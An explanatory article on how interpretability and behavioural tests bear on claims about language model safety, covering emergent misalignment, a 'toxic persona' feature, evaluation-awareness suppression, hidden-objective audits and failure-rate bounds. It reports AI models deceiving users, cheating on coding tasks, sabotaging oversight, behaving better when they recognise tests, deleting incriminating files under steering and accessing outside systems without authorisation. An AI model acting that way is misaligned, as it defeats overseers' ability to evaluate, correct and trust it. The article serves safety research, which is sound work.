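Developers who can't prove what a language model will do can still gather evidence about its behaviour, including by testing its internal parts. How much these tests can show depends on what the developer wants to claim.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a chatbot sometimes deceives its users, and researchers find an SAE feature that seems involved. They could claim that the feature contributes to the deception, that changing the feature changes how often the chatbot deceives people, or that the chatbot will never deceive anyone once they switch the feature off.

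Let $B(x)$ be 1 if the chatbot deceives the user on input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $B'(x)$ be the same after the change to the feature. Ignoring randomness in the replies, the claims are:

| Claim | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Contribution | $B'(x) \ne B(x)$ for at least one input |
| Frequency | The average of $B'(x)$ differs from the average of $B(x)$ over a stated set of inputs |
| Never | $B'(x) = 0$ for every permitted input |

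To show that a feature contributes to a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. Showing that the feature is active isn't enough, because a model can encode information its task doesn't require. Hu and colleagues cite language models that do this with grammatical properties.

Showing that part of a network affects how often a chatbot deceives users requires a definition of deception, a set of inputs, enough runs with and without a change to that part, and a control, such as an equally large change to an unrelated feature. A part can affect individual responses without changing the overall frequency. Suppose the chatbot deceives the user on 10 of 100 prompts, and removing an attention head prevents the deception on four of them but causes it on four of the other 90. Removing the head changes the outcome on eight prompts, but the rate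 is still 10%.

A single counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens, but no number of successful runs can prove such a claim. Joshi and colleagues use refusals to show how easily researchers can claim more than their tests support. If researchers can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, they know only that the layer contains that information. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tried. They still don't know whether other mechanisms also produce refusals, or whether the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

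### A feature that gives early warning

Further training on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make a model give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, after further training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model:

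1. They ran GPT-4o before and after the bad training on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers, and recorded the activity of 2.1 million SAE features in the middle layer.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and kept 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token. They adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
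4. They selected the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, and read the texts that activated each one.

The strongest, feature 10, is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and steering away from it suppressed them in the retrained models.

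The first two steps tested parts, because they measured the features' activity without grading any answers. The steering step changed a part, but its result came from a behavioural test: another model graded the whole model's answers for malicious intent. Together, the steps support a frequency claim about those 44 prompts.

The rise in feature 10's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The test wasn't fully independent because Wang and colleagues had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features.

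In models trained on a mix of good and bad data, feature 10 was already substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Malicious answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activity was therefore an early warning of what more bad data would do, but it doesn't show that the model trained on 5% bad data would ever have misbehaved.

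In another case, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the standard prompts, but feature 10 was more active than before. In other behavioural tests, this model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The internal test detected a problem that the main behavioural test had missed.

Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it easily, and were comparing a model before and after brief training. They also ranked the features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts. Feature 10 and three sarcasm-related features were still in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to recognise them as the important ones.

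Outside researchers can run the same kind of test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes steering such features up in aligned models and down in misaligned ones, using open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

Auditing is harder when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Marks and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 by auditing a model with a planted hidden objective, which meant the findings could be checked against a known answer. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature has tested one part of the model, but still needs to observe the whole model's behaviour to confirm that it pursues the objective. A successful audit shows that the auditor's tools can find at least one planted objective. Finding nothing in another model is weaker evidence that it has no hidden objective, because one that arose during ordinary training may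 be harder to find than a planted one.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It weakens behavioural evidence, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test might behave differently in real use. Developers can try to suppress the internal representations involved in this recognition.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an experiment of this kind. Anthropic chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Anthropic steered the model away from each direction and counted how often it took a misaligned action, such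 as deleting incriminating files.

| Test | Normal runs that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios offering a chance to misbehave | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0 | 0 |

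Anthropic chose and suppressed directions, which are parts of the model, and tested the whole model's behaviour by counting misaligned actions. On the first set of scenarios, the result supports a claim about how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic also steered the model along ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones and saw no misaligned actions, so not every strong disturbance makes the model misbehave.

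The control is incomplete because it matched the strength of the SAE features but not that of the four directions from prompt pairs. Anthropic also adjusted the steering strength by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without making the output incoherent. The second row of the table is weak evidence, since a few percent of 50 scenarios is only one or a few cases.

Anthropic also considers other explanations. A direction might combine evaluation awareness with good behaviour, so suppressing it would remove both, though the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such actions.

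The 8–9% isn't an estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because steering can put the model into states it never reaches by itself and the scenarios were unusually tempting. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. Anthropic concludes that the newer model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that its behaviour had also improved in other ways.

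### Internal evidence in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic has since used internal tests to decide which transcripts to examine. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated check on training transcripts. The software picked out those with unusually strong activity in features for deception, cheating, evaluation awareness or distress. It then grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour, so the features narrowed the search, but the whole model's behaviour determined which transcripts counted as worrying.

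This is a sensible way to find rare problems, but it can't measure how common they are. The software flagged activity in the top 1%, so some transcripts would qualify even if the model never deceived anyone. It could also miss deception that doesn't activate the chosen features.

Other cards report what the model represents. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The Claude Mythos 5 card, also from June, says the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The analyses describe what accompanies the reckless actions, but don't show how much less often the model would take them if a developer changed those representations.

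The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

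These scores come close to a claim about contribution. As Cheema objects, the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Repeating the suppression experiment would help provide one.

Anthropic's overall judgements have also relied heavily on behaviour. In September 2026, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of how whole models acted in incidents during cybersecurity tests.

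### When simpler detectors do better

If SAE features are good units, they should help detect things developers care about. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained detectors to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data.

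Smith and colleagues compared detectors that used a few SAE features with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation vector. The linear probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE detectors did worse. The team had expected the SAE detectors to cope better with new jailbreaks, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less chance to pick up accidental patterns. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

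In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with simple alternatives under difficult conditions and found that the SAE probes had no consistent advantage. Simple methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, where SAEs had first seemed promising.

The linear probe is also an internal test, since it runs on the model's activations. Smith and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against SAE features being the best parts to use, but not against looking inside the model. A detector can also be useful even if the information it detects doesn't affect the model's behaviour. For example, a developer can use a probe that reliably recognises harmful requests to block them.

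Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reconcile these results with the successes in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, arguing that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Harmful intent was a known concept, but nobody had labelled examples of a toxic persona before the search through GPT-4o's features. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods.

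### Whether two analysts would report the same mechanism

Internal tests may also serve as evidence for regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. A provider could base part of this documentation on a circuit, but different searches can find different circuits for the same task.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much an analyst's choices change the resulting statement about a circuit. He used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to answer "Mary". He varied seven choices, including the search method, the ablation method and the score used to judge the circuit, and took every option from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread.

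Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. Mahale measured disagreement with a flip rate, the chance that two of these combinations lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of $N$ combinations produce statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

For example, if six of ten analysts name the early layers and four name the late layers, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 53%.

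| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All the analysts' choices may vary | 73.2% |
| Everyone uses the same score for judging circuits | 59.4% |
| The statement names only the layers, and both circuits are the same size | 27.1% |

The most common statement, that a widely spread circuit in the early layers was responsible, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next most common, that a small circuit in the late layers was responsible, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of defensible choices lead to it, depending on how strict the regulator is. No statement in the study reached 80%.

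Mahale tested whether the circuits were different descriptions of a single mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying, by comparing which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, almost exactly the agreement expected by chance between two unrelated circuits that are each right 72% of the time. The circuits were therefore not interchangeable.

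The headline figure probably overstates how much careful analysts disagree. A third of the surviving circuits had only ten edges, and average accuracy at some sizes was barely above 50%, so an analyst who required a circuit to perform the task well would reject many of them. More than half of the survivors also came from one scoring method, because the threshold rejected almost none of its circuits. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, they disagreed less than random circuits did, so they contain some information about the model.

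The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a repeat on Pythia-160M, but nobody yet knows whether the result holds for larger models. Still, the statements in the study were only about where in the network a behaviour came from, and it is a much stronger claim that a behaviour will never occur.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

A behavioural test needs no agreement about circuits. The tester runs the whole system, counts the failures and works out what failure rates the result rules out. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

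$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With $n = 3{,}000$, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. The bound also requires independent trials. Suppose the tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model either always fails a scenario or never does. The 3,000 trials then contain only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10% of scenarios.

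Serious failures can be much rarer than 0.1%. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real outside systems, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, 3,000 independent trials would have a 94% chance of showing no incidents. The search missed some transcripts that were later found to contain a fourth incident, so the reliability of a clean result depends on noticing failures as well as on running enough trials.

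The bound applies only to inputs like the ones tried, and a test can differ from real use in ways the tester doesn't intend. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment measured this effect of evaluation awareness from behaviour alone.

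*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, said the model's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, given how often it recognised tests.

### Can internal tests fill the gap?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) argues for looking inside the model because behavioural methods treat it as a black box and offer limited guarantees about new or hostile inputs. A feature may reveal a tendency before that tendency affects the model's answers, as feature 10 did with 5% bad data. Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being evaluated can bring out behaviour that ordinary tests would rarely or never show. Auditors can also use internal signals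 to choose which few transcripts to read out of many thousands.

An invented example shows how much a clean internal test could be worth. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden problem, and a feature raises an alarm on 90% of those models and on 10% of the others. If a model raises no alarm, the chance that it has the problem falls from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 1.2\%.$$

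This is useful evidence, and it doesn't require thousands of trials on each new model. But the 90% detection rate comes from models that researchers already knew had the problem. Suppose half of all problem models misbehave through some other part, so the feature flags them no more often than it flags healthy models. It then catches only half of all problem models, and a clean result leaves a 5.8% chance of a problem, almost five times as high as before.

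There is evidence that the unexamined parts of a network affect its behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active after bad training. A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity had fallen most. Reactivating some of these made misaligned models behave well again, although suppressing many of the same features in the original model did little to make it malicious. A monitor built only from the first study's features would not track these decreases.

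Different features also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with feature 10 led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal actions but not to make more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. No misaligned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

Developers could respond by blocking every reply on which a known warning feature is active. Let $K$ mean that the feature is active and $B$ that the system misbehaves. Before the block, the failure rate is

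$$\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \text{ and } K) + \Pr(B \text{ and not } K).$$

The block removes the first term, which may make the system much safer. The second term covers misbehaviour through every other part, and measuring it requires another behavioural test. If the blocked system also completes 3,000 trials without a failure, those trials give a bound of 0.1%, the same as before the block.

To claim a lower rate, the developer would need to know what share of misbehaviour the feature accounts for. If the rate was at most 0.1% before the feature was blocked, and the feature is active in 90% of failures, the remaining rate is at most 0.01%. The developer can't estimate that share from a model with no observed failures, but can estimate it from models it has deliberately trained to misbehave, provided those models fail through the same parts as the model it plans to release.
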